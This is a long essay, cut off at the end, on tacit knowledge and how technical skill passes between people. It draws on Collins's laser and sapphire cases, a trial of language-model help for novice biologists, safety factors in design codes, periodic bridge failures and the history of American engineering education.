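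Collins described one such mistake in an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The current comes from a large, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it suddenly. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the top electrode. The laser would not work because the lead would be too long. People who had visited a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

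The length matters because a longer lead has more inductance, which opposes changes in the current. In a simple circuit the current reaches its peak after a time

*t* = (π/2) √(*LC*)

where *L* is the inductance and *C* measures how much charge the capacitor holds at a given voltage. A lead four times as long has roughly four times the inductance, so the pulse takes about twice as long to build up, which may give an arc time to form. On a circuit diagram, though, a lead is just a line, and its length means nothing. The physicists would have known what inductance was, but not that it mattered here, so in Collins's later terms this was relational tacit knowledge.

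### How good were the papers?

The failures are weaker evidence against learning from documents than they seem, because the early articles were not meant as instructions. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Some scientists thought the early articles would have misled a builder more than they helped. In the 2021 interview, Collins recalled that the journals had contained very good information, but what scientists told him at the time is probably more reliable.

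Scientists also held things back in person, because most of the university groups saw one another as competitors. Several answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing, and one said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". So some of what the laboratories learned from visits was ordinary information that scientists had chosen not to publish.

A fairer test was just beginning when Collins published. A newer article gave scale drawings, photographs and even manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university laboratory had started to build a laser from it. The laboratory's members still began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed. His 1985 book *Changing Order*, in a passage reproduced on the course page *Collins*, still reported that no scientist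 had succeeded using written sources alone.

Learners often failed even when they had contact with someone who had built the laser. According to the same passage, they were unlikely to succeed without spending an extended period with such a person, and some never succeeded, even when information seemed to flow freely. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

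The experts could not pass on everything that mattered because they did not know all of it themselves. One laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. The struggling laboratory needed to be told which instructions it could ignore, and Collins estimates that talking to others could have saved it about six months and £2,000.

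### The sapphire measurements

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a case in which secrecy mattered less. Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a very long time when struck. Such a material vibrates at a very pure pitch, so its own vibrations are less likely to be confused with the signal. The quality factor, *Q*, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second, its vibration shrinks to half its original size in a time

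*t* = *Q* ln 2 / (π*f*) ≈ 0.22 *Q* / *f*

For about twenty years a group at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had reported values of up to 4×10⁸ for sapphire. Until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5×10⁷, despite attempts at universities in the United States, Australia and Scotland. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the Russian figure means that the vibration took 37 minutes to halve, while the best Western figure means that it took less than five. (Collins's paper mentions ringing that lasts for tens of years, which cannot be right for these crystals.)

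To measure *Q*, the experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber. An electric field sets it ringing. The experimenter then switches the field off and uses a laser to watch the vibration of one end die away. The difficulty is that energy also escapes into the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air. These losses add up:

1/*Q*(measured) = 1/*Q*(crystal) + 1/*Q*(everything else)

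If the crystal's true value is 4×10⁸ and a laboratory measures 5×10⁷, seven-eighths of the lost energy is escaping outside the crystal. Bad technique therefore nearly always makes the result too low, which was a reason to believe the Russians. But crystals vary, and Western physicists could not rule out that the Russians had special ones.

In the summer of 1998 physicists from the University of Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They measured no high values of *Q* on either visit. Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and in mid-June, after another week's work, the group measured a *Q* of more than 10⁸. It got a similar result from sapphire grown in America, so the high value did not depend on Russian crystals. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurements at Stanford with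 no Russian present.

### What Checkhov did differently

The Glasgow group had been hanging its crystals from steel piano wire. Checkhov used very fine Chinese silk, because the Russians had found that other silk gave lower values. Tungsten wire could be better still, but it needed exactly the right polish and a carefully adjusted clamp, so the experimenters saved it for a final measurement.

The thread also needed grease where it touched the crystal. With too little, the thread stuck and slipped, and with too much, the crystal wobbled. One method was to hang the crystal first on a thicker thread rubbed with lard, which left a thin greasy track for the silk to sit in. The other was to run the silk across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. Some people's skin worked much better than others', and the Glasgow researchers began to record in their notebooks whose grease was on the thread.

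Checkhov also used a much shorter pendulum. A hanging thread can vibrate at many frequencies, and if one of them is close to the crystal's own, the crystal loses energy to the thread. The gap between the thread's frequencies is inversely proportional to its length, so a shorter thread is less likely to match the crystal by accident. The Glasgow group had used threads about as long as those planned for the real detectors, which was sensible for another purpose.

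The Glasgow group had also been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved the pumping time and accepted a poorer vacuum until the final measurement, so he could try more arrangements in a day. The group's leader said that above all they had learned patience. They used to accept a value once several runs in a morning had produced it, but Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days before he believed it.

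Collins uses the case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass on by personal contact:

- *Concealed knowledge*: an expert keeps a trick to herself, or a journal has no room for it.
- *Mismatched salience*: the expert and the learner pay attention to different things, as with the nylon strips. Collins thinks the short pendulum and the poorer vacuum were either concealed or overlooked in this way.
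- *Ostensive knowledge*: people can show it or point to it, but cannot convey it in words, diagrams or photographs. An example is what the right amount of grease looks like.
- *Unrecognized knowledge*: the expert does something without realizing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit. In the working-paper version, Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, gives the example of the varnish that Stradivarius used on his violins and taught his apprentices to use.
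- *Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge*: people can do something, such as speak grammatically, without knowing how they do it. Collins saw no sign that the Russians passed on any of this, because both groups already shared the general language of science.

Most of the Russian technique could therefore be written down, and some of it had been. In a book published in English in 1985, Braginsky and two colleagues wrote that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. The book also included a drawing of a crystal on a very short pendulum, but readers could easily have assumed it was not to scale. As with the laser, readers could not tell which details to take seriously.

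Collins's paper describes the silk, the lard, the pendulum and the days of small adjustments, which makes it a better guide to the measurement than anything the Glasgow group seems to have had in 1998. A reader would still have to find out by trial how much grease is enough. The case therefore supports writing techniques down more than Collins's emphasis on visits suggests, although it took visits to discover what was worth recording.

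### Trust came before success

After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian results were correct, though nobody had shown them a high value. They stayed confident even when they could not get a high value from a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left them and said was very good. In three weeks they tried twenty different suspensions and measured no value above 2×10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said.

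An outsider might have taken this as an excuse, but the Glasgow leader told Collins that he never doubted Checkhov. He trusted him partly because they had worked so well together, and partly because Checkhov kept correctly predicting which small changes would improve the result and which would make it worse. Those predictions were good evidence of Checkhov's skill, but only indirect evidence about sapphire.

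Trust matters because it affects how long a laboratory should keep trying. Suppose that each run has a 2% chance of success if the reported result is genuine, and none if it is not. Even if the result is genuine, a laboratory has a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row. A group that began by thinking the result 50% likely to be genuine should consider it 27% likely after 50 failures, and might reasonably give up. A group that began at 95% should still be 87% sure, and would be right to continue, since even a genuine result takes about 114 runs to give a 90% chance of success.

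Collins proposes that scientists report how hard a result was to get. In his invented example, scientists write that their first success took 17 months and around 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. A reader who had failed 50 times would then know that this was no reason for doubt. The information would take up only a few lines, and it could give readers some of the confidence that the Glasgow group had to travel to Moscow to get. Collins concedes that, by the present conventions of scientific writing, admitting such difficulties would look like weakness.

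Collins also mentions that in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication of the Russian results, using tungsten wire. If the replication was independent, a visit was not essential. The Russians had nobody to visit either. Contact is better understood as a way to save time, but Collins does not report how long the Australians took, so we cannot tell from this case how much time the visits saved. It is also hard to separate the effect of Checkhov's advice from that of hard work, because during one of his visits the group he was visiting spent 90 hours in the laboratory in about a week.

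### Can a society forget how to do something?

If skill passes mainly from person to person, it could be lost if the people who have it train no successors. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that nuclear weapons would be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense" if design work stopped and the designers taught nobody. The physics would remain in textbooks, but people who wanted to build the weapons again would partly have to reinvent them.

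The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* reports that the Soviet Union and Britain each took longer to copy the first American design than the Americans had taken to create it, even though the Soviet designers had a detailed description from a spy. Designers at the American weapons laboratories also insisted in interviews that their enormous computer programs had not removed the need for human judgment.

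The comparison of times is weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because these projects also depended on money, industry and scarce materials, and the Soviet Union was recovering from a devastating war. The British case does not fit a simple explanation based on personal contact, since several British scientists had worked on the original project. Perhaps a few people could not bring back the skills of an organization that had employed thousands. Later designers would also know that it could be done, and the sapphire case suggests that this helps a great deal. Mackenzie and Spinardi themselves warn against complacency about the spread of weapons.

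### Novices with no teacher

Collins studied trained physicists, who already had most of the skills they needed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether AI language models help people with almost no laboratory experience do practical biology, because some of the skills involved could be misused.

In a trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people, most of them undergraduates, were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training and a short course on using language models, but nobody taught them any laboratory technique, and they could not ask anyone outside for help. The main measure was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people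 with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%).

This difference is far too small to show that the models did harm, and the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with a success rate with the models anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. People with the models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The researchers had simplified some of the work and supplied the equipment and materials. More capable models have appeared since.

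The main limitation for the question of personal contact is that neither group had a teacher. Collins would predict the low success rates, but one would also expect them if the tasks were too hard for eight weeks. Nine people finished the sequence without a teacher, so a teacher was not strictly necessary for this simplified version.

One result should make people cautious about claiming that a skill can only be learned in person. The researchers expected one task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only group and 69% of the group with language models completed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Collins wrote that words, diagrams and photographs cannot convey ostensive knowledge, but he did not mention film, which can show any number of people a movement or what "enough" looks like.

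### How to separate contact from effort, time and trust

A visit from an expert brings several things at once. The hosts get advice, but they also work harder, set aside more time and become more confident that the result is real. To separate these, researchers could ask teams of physics graduate students to repeat the sapphire measurement with identical equipment and a fixed number of hours in the laboratory. They would randomly give each team one of four kinds of help:

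- the published articles;
- a full guide, with film, written by an observer who had watched experts at work;
- the full guide and a week with a physicist who had studied it but never made the measurement;
- the full guide and a week with a physicist who had mastered the measurement.

Half the teams in each group would also get proof that their own crystal had a high *Q*, such as a certificate from an independent laboratory. Comparing them with the other teams would show how much trust matters. A visitor who had only read the guide would provide company and encouragement, so any further benefit from the expert's visit would have to come from her experience.

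If an expert's visit raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, about 23 teams in each group, or 92 in all, would usually be enough to detect the difference. That is a large study for this field; Collins had only seven British laboratories. If the teams with the guide did as well as those with the expert, laboratories could spend less on travel and more on good guides. If the expert's teams did much better, the researchers could study recordings of her visits, add what the guide had missed, and repeat the comparison to see how much of the gap remained.

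## Do safety factors and design codes keep the experience behind them?

Engineers have to be able to use a design code without consulting the people who wrote it. An engineer who applies a required safety factor of 1.5 benefits from other people's successes and failures, but she usually receives only the number. If she does not know what it allows for, she may count on the same margin twice or keep paying for a margin that is no longer needed.

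### What a safety factor allows for

Designers add a margin because they cannot know loads and strengths exactly. Snow may lie deeper than the records suggest, and a batch of steel may be weaker than the samples. The theory may simplify how a joint behaves, and a builder may leave out a bar. Ebner (1957), in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements*, lists similar sources of error for aircraft: assumed loads, calculated stresses, material properties and part dimensions.

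Committees long set safety margins by experience. A committee could raise the allowable stress if structures designed to it stood up well, and lower it or add a rule if some fell. In a 1980 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Bruce Ellingwood and three other engineers wrote that allowable stresses reflected "the profession's feeling about the relative variability of various materials". Steel designers could use 66% of the stress at which the metal starts to stretch permanently, a safety factor of about 1.5. Timber designers could use only 20 to 25% of the strength of small flawless samples, a factor of 4 to 5, partly because real timber has knots.

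A single safety factor can overstate how safe a structure is when two loads oppose each other. In the report's example, a tower's weight causes 400 pounds per square inch of compression and the expected wind causes 500 of tension on one side, which leaves a net tension of 100. The material can bear 200, so the tower seems to have a safety factor of 2. But if the wind load is 20% greater than expected, the wind's tension rises to 600, the net tension reaches 200, and the tower cracks. The report cites this as the cause of the failure of the cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England.

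### Separate factors and a reliability index

Modern codes put separate factors on strength and on each load. The reduced resistance must be at least as large as the increased loads:

φ*R* ≥ γ₁*Q*₁ + γ₂*Q*₂ + …

Here *R* is the nominal strength of the part, φ is a number below 1, the *Q*s are the effects of the different loads, and the γs are usually above 1. The 1980 report recommended multiplying the weight of a building by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6, because designers can predict the building's weight more accurately. Where weight helps to resist the wind, the designer must multiply the weight by only 0.9 and the wind load by 1.3. For the tower, this gives 650 − 360 = 290 pounds per square inch of tension. The material can bear only 200, so the tower fails the check.

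To choose the factors, code writers need a measure of safety that takes account of how much loads and strengths vary. The usual one is the *reliability index*, which in its simplest form is

β = ln(*R*/*Q*) / √(*V*_R² + *V*_Q²)

In this formula, *R* and *Q* are the average strength and the average load, and each *V* is the standard deviation divided by the average. The numerator measures how far the average strength exceeds the average load, and the denominator measures how much the two vary. A part with a larger β is less likely to meet a load greater than its strength.

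| | *R*/*Q* | *V*_R | *V*_Q | β | Notional chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part made of a consistent material | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.693 / 0.239 ≈ 2.9 | about 1 in 550 |
| Part made of a variable material | 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.916 / 0.361 ≈ 2.5 | about 1 in 180 |

The second part has the larger ratio of strength to load but is about three times as likely to fail. It would need a ratio of about 2.85 to be as safe as the first. The formula is an approximation that works for scatters up to about 0.30. The second case is at that limit, but the exact version gives almost the same results (3.0 and 2.5).

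The National Bureau of Standards report calls such probabilities "notional", because engineers seldom have enough data on very high loads or very low strengths to calculate the real ones. They are useful mainly for comparing designs. As a rough guide, *Load and Resistance Factor Design* equates a one-unit increase in β with a tenfold drop in the probability of failure.

### Old judgment inside new formulas

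Calculating the index does not settle how large it should be. NIST, the bureau's successor, writes that code writers must answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" for society. The 1980 team answered it by working out how safe existing practice was. They calculated β for many kinds of beams, columns, walls and joints that met the 1979 specifications. The averages were about 3.0 for the weight of buildings, their contents and snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. The team then chose load factors that would reproduce those values, a method engineers call *calibration*.

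Individual results varied far more than these averages. A typical brick wall had a β of 7.4 with inspection of the bricklayers' work and 4.7 without it. A concrete beam with minimum stirrups had a β of only 2.0 against shear. Separate committees for each material had produced these differences without planning them or using a common measure, and the 1980 report left the committees free to keep their own levels.

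The lower values for wind and earthquakes were harder to defend. Taken literally, a β of 1.75 means that 1 part in 25 will reach its limit within the team's 50-year period. The team suspected that real buildings do better, because cladding and neighbouring parts share loads that the calculations assign to a single part, but it could not show how much better. It gave the profession four choices: prove that the simple wind and earthquake calculations are already cautious, prove that other loads have more margin than they need, explain why less safety is appropriate for wind and earthquakes, or raise the factors. The team saw arguments for and against each and left the decision to a wider debate. In the meantime, it kept the old difference between these loads and others in its formulas.

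Calibration resembles Goldberg's method of deriving formulas from clinicians' decisions, but Goldberg could check his formulas against independent diagnoses. Code writers have few collapses to check their factors against. So if the old practice wasted steel, the new factors will waste it too. If a formula for strength is wrong, as the shear formula was at Sleipner, calibration may not expose the error.

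The method therefore preserves the profession's past decisions better than the reasons for them. It still improves on a bare number, because an engineer can see the level of safety the committee aimed for and recalculate the factors when better data arrive.

### The aircraft factor of 1.5

Aircraft designers work out the *limit load*, the greatest load they expect in service, and multiply it by 1.5 to get the load the structure has to survive. American regulations for airliners still require this factor, and engineers have argued about its meaning for most of its history.

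*Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978) traces the history of the US Air Force's safety factor. In the 1920s designers generally assumed a factor of 2, but the rules specified only the load at which an aircraft could break and did not limit what pilots could do. In 1924 James Doolittle reached 7.8 times the force of gravity in a fighter designed for 8.5. The Army raised the design figure for fighters to 12.

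Flight tests around 1930 measured loads on the tail of another fighter at about two-thirds of the design load. One report assumed a safety factor of 2, which meant service loads should not exceed half the design load, and concluded that the requirement should rise. A second report assumed a factor of 1.5, which put the limit at two-thirds, and took the same measurements as support. The highest wing load in these tests would have suggested a factor of 1.33.

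The Army Air Corps adopted a safety factor of 1.5 as a general requirement in 1934. Its engineers had noticed that aircraft often flew at two-thirds of their design load without harm, and a larger factor would have meant heavier aircraft or tighter limits on pilots. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps's structural specification two years later, recalled that the number was "an opinion of what was representative of service flight operations".

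Many writers later assumed that the factor of 1.5 came from the aluminium alloy that was then coming into use, which breaks at about 1.5 times the stress at which it starts to stretch permanently. Muller and Schmid reject this explanation, because the Air Corps had already used 1.5 for tails in 1930, when the alloy in use had a ratio of about 1.7. But the assumption led the head of the Air Corps's structures branch to seriously consider lowering the factor in 1939, because newer alloys had a smaller ratio. He left the factor unchanged after someone explained that it covered several other uncertainties.

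What it covers is still disputed. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, write from long experience at NASA that the factor is for unexpectedly high loads, the extra bending that these cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed. They insist that it does not cover mistakes in the analysis or variation in materials. Others have thought that it does:

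| Source | Errors in stress analysis | Variation in material strength | Variation in thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation given in 1939 | Covered | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Ebner | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Zipay and colleagues | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, within tolerance |

Part of the disagreement may come from changes in practice. Aerospace engineers now take material strengths from handbooks that already allow statistically for weak samples, so they no longer need the safety factor to cover them. But confusion about what the factor covers is dangerous. If a pilot exceeds the limit load by 25%, and an analyst has underestimated the stress by 25% because she thought the factor would cover her error, the stress reaches 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56 times what the designer expected, and the part breaks.

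Zipay and colleagues think misunderstandings about the safety factor persist because many aerospace courses do not teach where it came from or how to apply it. Engineers learn about it from one another at work, and they pass on mistakes too.

Two other numbers at NASA also came to be used without their original conditions. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, engineers agreed that a calculated factor of 2.0 was enough for modifications to Air Force payloads that had already passed full strength tests. This and similar cases led to an informal rule that a structure with a factor of 2.0 needed no testing at all. The common spacecraft factor of 1.4 began with the booster for a planned spaceplane, whose engineers used it with a margin of 1.1 against permanent stretching. Later programmes kept the 1.4 and dropped the 1.1, although they added other safeguards, such as updating the flight software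 on launch day to limit the loads.

Even a correct explanation of a safety factor is of little use without the load it multiplies. Ebner compares the American rules for very heavy aircraft with the German rules of 1936. The Germans required a factor of 1.8 and the Americans only 1.5, but the Americans assumed a limit load of 2.5 times the aircraft's weight and the Germans about 2.0. The American rules therefore required more strength despite their smaller factor, at 3.75 times the weight compared with about 3.6.

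Few airliners have broken up because of excessive loads, which suggests that a safety factor of 1.5 is large enough, at least alongside everything else that designers and pilots do. It does not show that 1.4 would be too small. Ordinary flight records cannot settle the matter either. *Note on Aircraft Structural Failures and Factors for Safety*, a reply to "Factors of Safety – or of Habit?", objects that nearly all such records come from aircraft that did not break up. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, favour calibrated factors of the kind used for buildings. Zipay and colleagues estimate that cutting the factor to 1.4 would save only about 4% of an aircraft's structural weight, so replacing a number that seems to work would bring limited benefit.

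### Bridge failures thirty years apart

Henry Petroski, an American civil engineer who wrote widely about failure, thought that a profession can forget the reasons for its caution at fairly regular intervals. He drew on a 1977 thesis by Paul Sibly, who studied metal bridges that collapsed after engineers extended existing methods to new situations. According to American Scientist, Sibly and his adviser, Alastair Walker, noticed that the collapses came roughly thirty years apart. Discover lists the Dee bridge (1847), the Tay (1879), Quebec (1907), Tacoma Narrows (1940) and West Gate (1970), which failed 28 to 33 years apart.

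Sibly found that before each collapse designers had been making spans longer or more slender, trusting their analysis more, or reducing the safety factor. Petroski's explanation was that the first engineers to build a new type of bridge are careful because they know how little they understand it. After the type succeeds, their successors treat it as routine and extend it further. Thirty years is about how long one generation of engineers takes to replace another. On this view, the younger engineers inherit the form of the bridge and the methods of calculation, but not the worries of the people who developed them.

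Tacoma Narrows fits this explanation well. The George Washington Bridge in New York opened in 1931 with a span of 1,067 metres and no stiffening truss. It was steady largely because its deck was wide and extremely heavy. Designers of later suspension bridges copied its slender look but used much lighter decks. The bridge at Tacoma, in Washington State, had a span of 853 metres, but its deck was only 12 metres wide and its girders 2.4 metres deep, about 1/350 of the span. The deck moved up and down in light winds from its opening in July 1940. On 7 November, in a wind of about 68 kilometres an hour, it began to twist violently and fell into the water.

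The designers had allowed for the steady sideways push of a much stronger wind, but had not considered that a moderate wind could make the deck oscillate until it broke apart. A larger safety factor on the sideways push would not have addressed this, because a safety factor only increases loads that are already in the calculation.

Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and engineers had published accounts of it, so the experience was not tacit. Designers in the 1930s could have read these accounts, but they had little reason to think that the failure of a small, old-fashioned bridge was relevant to their own. Petroski (1995), in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, concludes that engineers seem to pay least attention to past failures during long periods of rapid technical progress, such as the one in bridge building from the 1840s to the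 1930s.

A change of method can also remove a protection that nobody had written down. According to AISC (2006), welded Liberty ships broke up during the Second World War in conditions that would not have threatened riveted ships. A crack in a riveted hull often stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can run into the next plate.

The thirty-year timetable is much less convincing than the idea that engineers forget. Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*, asks whether the timetable could be a coincidence. It could be, because many more than five bridges collapsed in those years. The Ashtabula railway bridge in Ohio, for example, fell in 1876 and is not on the list. If the first and last dates are fixed and the other three fall at random between them, the chance that all four gaps will be between 28 and 33 years is about 1 in 4,000. But if there were 40 collapses to choose from,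 there would be 8,436 ways to pick the middle three, and on average about two of them would look this regular by luck.

Sibly considered only collapses that followed the extension of an existing method. This criterion narrowed the choice, but he still had to decide which collapses met it, and he knew their dates when he did so.

Petroski's forecasts are a better test, because he made them in advance. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reports his prediction that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables attached to towers, would fail catastrophically around 2000. In American Scientist's *Past and Future Failures* (2004), he offered footbridges as the latest example of the cycle. After a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range". His forecast is very hard to prove wrong if it can be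 applied to other types of bridge and to a failure seven years late.

Researchers could test the explanation separately from the timetable by listing every large bridge of each type, including those that never failed, and checking whether later examples failed more often than early ones of similar size.

### Publishing the reasons

The most direct remedy is to publish the reasons with the rule. Some codes have a commentary that explains each clause, and some committees issue background documents with the data and calculations. For example, BSI's *Background paper to the NA to BS EN 1992-1-1* accompanies the annex that sets Britain's own values for the European concrete code. Thousands of designers use a national code, so writing such a document takes little effort per reader.

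The two histories above show why it helps to write down the reasons for a safety factor. The 1980 report records why American codes accepted a lower reliability index (β) for wind, including the data, the method and the question that the team could not settle. To trace the origin of the aircraft factor, Muller and Schmid had to rely mainly on the later recollections of two engineers who had taken part in the work. If those men had written nothing, the story about aluminium might have been the only explanation left.

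But publishing a document does not ensure that anyone reads it. Muller and Schmid's history came out in 1978, and more than thirty years later Zipay and colleagues were still correcting experienced analysts. A commentary would probably help more if it stated, next to the rule, what the number covers, what it does not cover, and which structures it came from. At Tacoma, a note that the usual wind check assumed a heavy or stiff deck might have made a designer reconsider. To write that note, someone would first have had to realize that the check depended on this assumption, and hardly anyone did until the bridge fell.

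A *performance-based* code states what a structure must achieve and lets the designer choose how. A conventional code might require a water tank to have walls of a certain thickness, whereas a performance-based one would require the tank to hold water without leaking. This makes the purpose explicit, and a designer with a new material does not have to follow a thickness meant for an old one. But she has to prove that her tank will not leak, and the official who checks it has to be able to judge her proof, so a small office may reasonably prefer a specified thickness. A performance-based code also depends on listing the right requirements. A requirement that the bridge resist wind would have changed little at Tacoma Narrows, because the designers believed that theirs did.

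A large revision of the Eurocodes, Europe's common standards for structural design, is under way and will test these remedies. The first generation appeared between 2002 and 2007. BSI's *Eurocodes from European ambition to the next generation of structural standards* lists clearer wording, fewer ambiguities and newer science among the aims of the second generation. CEN/TC 250, the committee responsible, set 30 March 2026 as the last date for sending the final texts to national standards bodies, which must publish them by 30 September 2027 and withdraw the first generation by 30 March 2028.

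In October 2026, designers in several countries still normally use the old Eurocodes. In Britain, BSI advises designers to treat them as the applicable standards until the 2028 date unless the relevant authority says otherwise. Ireland plans to adopt the whole new set by the end of March 2027, according to its standards body, NSAI (2026). Standard Norway's *Next generation Eurocodes (second-generation)* gives the beginning of 2028 as the date for Norway.

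The European Commission is holding webinars this October and November in which committee members explain the technical background to the main changes in the Eurocodes. Until 2028, a designer can check the same beam against both the first and second generations of the codes. If the second requires more steel, she can learn from a good background document whether the committee had new test results or decided to accept less risk. She needs to know this to judge whether an older building designed to the first generation is a concern.

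## What engineering education gained and lost by leaving the shop

A background document helps only an engineer who has learned to ask what assumptions are behind a number. Nineteenth-century American engineers mostly learned this habit in machine shops and on building sites. Engineers now train mainly in classrooms, and Ferguson thought the profession had lost some of its judgment as a result. Historians have documented the move to classrooms well, but hardly anyone has measured its effect on judgment.

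### The shop and the school

When work began on a canal near Boston after 1793, no school in the United States taught engineering. Seely (1999), in *European Contributions to American Engineering Education*, reports that the surveyors' levels were off by 41 feet on one six-mile stretch. The canal company sent for William Weston, who had learned on British canals and had no formal schooling. He taught the Americans to seal the bed with clay and to build the locks of stone.

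John Jervis learned engineering on the Erie Canal, where he started as an axeman in 1817. Within a year he was carrying the surveyors' measuring rod, and in 1819 he took charge of a 17-mile section. He read mathematics and hydraulics in the winters, and later designed the aqueduct that supplied New York City with water for more than a century. Jervis trained young men the same way, but he saw a weakness in this training. In 1830 he complained that eminent engineers had never asked about the principles behind their work or whether it would apply elsewhere.

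Mechanical engineers once trained in machine shops, where an apprentice learned to use the tools, read drawings and judge what a part would cost to make. In *The Mechanical Engineer in America* (1967), the historian Monte Calvert described a long contest between this "shop culture" and a "school culture" built on mathematics and science. The contest was about status as well as knowledge. According to the National Academies, well-connected entrepreneurs dominated the American Society of Mechanical Engineers when it began in 1880, while the younger, school-trained members were employees of large companies. Professors preferred theory partly because, according to the same source, they wanted academic respectability at a time when the honour society Phi Beta Kappa would not admit engineering students.

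Some schools tried to provide both kinds of training. At Worcester Polytechnic Institute, students spent most of the day in a workshop beside machinists. By the 1890s the workshop was selling what it made, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Educating the Engineer of 2020* (2005). Cornell also built its mechanical course around shop work until Robert Thurston arrived in 1885. Thurston, whom Downey (2007) describes as the "savvy architect" of school culture in Calvert's account, replaced much of the machine-tool practice with calculation and wanted laboratories for real research. He still thought practical experience was necessary, but he expected graduates to get it in their first jobs.

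Lerman's *Training Children, Imagining Industrial Adulthoods* describes how even professors worried about the disappearance of the "Yankee whittling boy", who had trained his hand and eye before he reached college. A school that cut its workshop in 1890 could assume that many students had grown up mending things, but the same timetable might have worked less well for their grandchildren.

Sinclair warns in *Local History and National Culture* that histories of the profession mostly describe its leaders and give little idea of whether an ordinary shop-trained engineer did better work than an ordinary graduate. Herman Schneider, who had worked his way through Lehigh University, examined the records of its other graduates and found that most of those who showed marked ability early in their careers had also worked while they were students. The jobs may not explain their ability, since determined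 people may be more likely to take such jobs, and Schneider would also have needed to know how many of the mediocre graduates had worked. His finding led the University of Cincinnati to start a programme in 1906 in which 27 students alternated between classes and industry, at first every week.

### How theory came to dominate

By 1900 most engineers entered the profession through college, but the colleges still taught practice. Every student learned to survey and draw, and some rode locomotives to measure their efficiency. Invention & Technology's *Shop-Based* places Georgia Tech's change from a vocational to an analytical course between 1888 and the mid-1920s. Most schools changed more slowly, partly because employers wanted graduates who could start work at once.

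Seely credits much of the change to engineers trained in Europe. Stephen Timoshenko, a Russian who arrived in the United States in 1922, was astonished by how little his American students knew about the strength of materials. They could not use the newer methods for calculating how beams bend, and most had never tested a material to measure how it stretched. So practical training had not given them all the practical knowledge they needed. Timoshenko taught other professors at a summer school in Michigan from 1929 and wrote textbooks that spread his methods. At the California Institute of Technology, Theodore von Kármán brought mathematical analysis to aircraft design. Harald Westergaard, a Dane at the University of Illinois, used theory to calculate stresses in road slabs and large dams.

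During the Second World War, physicists held many of the key posts in the laboratories that developed radar and the atomic bomb, and they received most of the credit. Seely calls the engineers' reaction "physics envy". Frederick Terman rebuilt Stanford's engineering courses around science and mathematics so that engineers would not come second to physicists again.

The federal government then paid for the change. In the 1930s, a research project of a few thousand dollars a year was large for an engineering school. After 1945, the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission gave grants of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. To win this money, schools hired professors with doctorates, many of whom had never worked in a company. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Makeover for Engineering Education* criticizes universities for still judging engineering professors largely by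 the standards of science faculties. A professor who spent her summers designing bridges would have less to show a promotion committee than one who published papers.

In 1960 Purdue University closed the summer surveying camp that its civil engineers had attended since 1914. By the middle of the decade, schools across the country had adopted curricula based on engineering science.

### Why the reformers had a case

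Shop training depends on a stock of earlier machines to learn from, and in 1940 there were hardly any radars or jet engines. Nor could anyone responsibly develop nuclear power by building reactors and seeing which ones overheated. Radar shows how much theory can save. The power of the echo from a target at distance *R* is

*P*(echo) = *P*(sent) × *A*²σ / (4πλ²*R*⁴)

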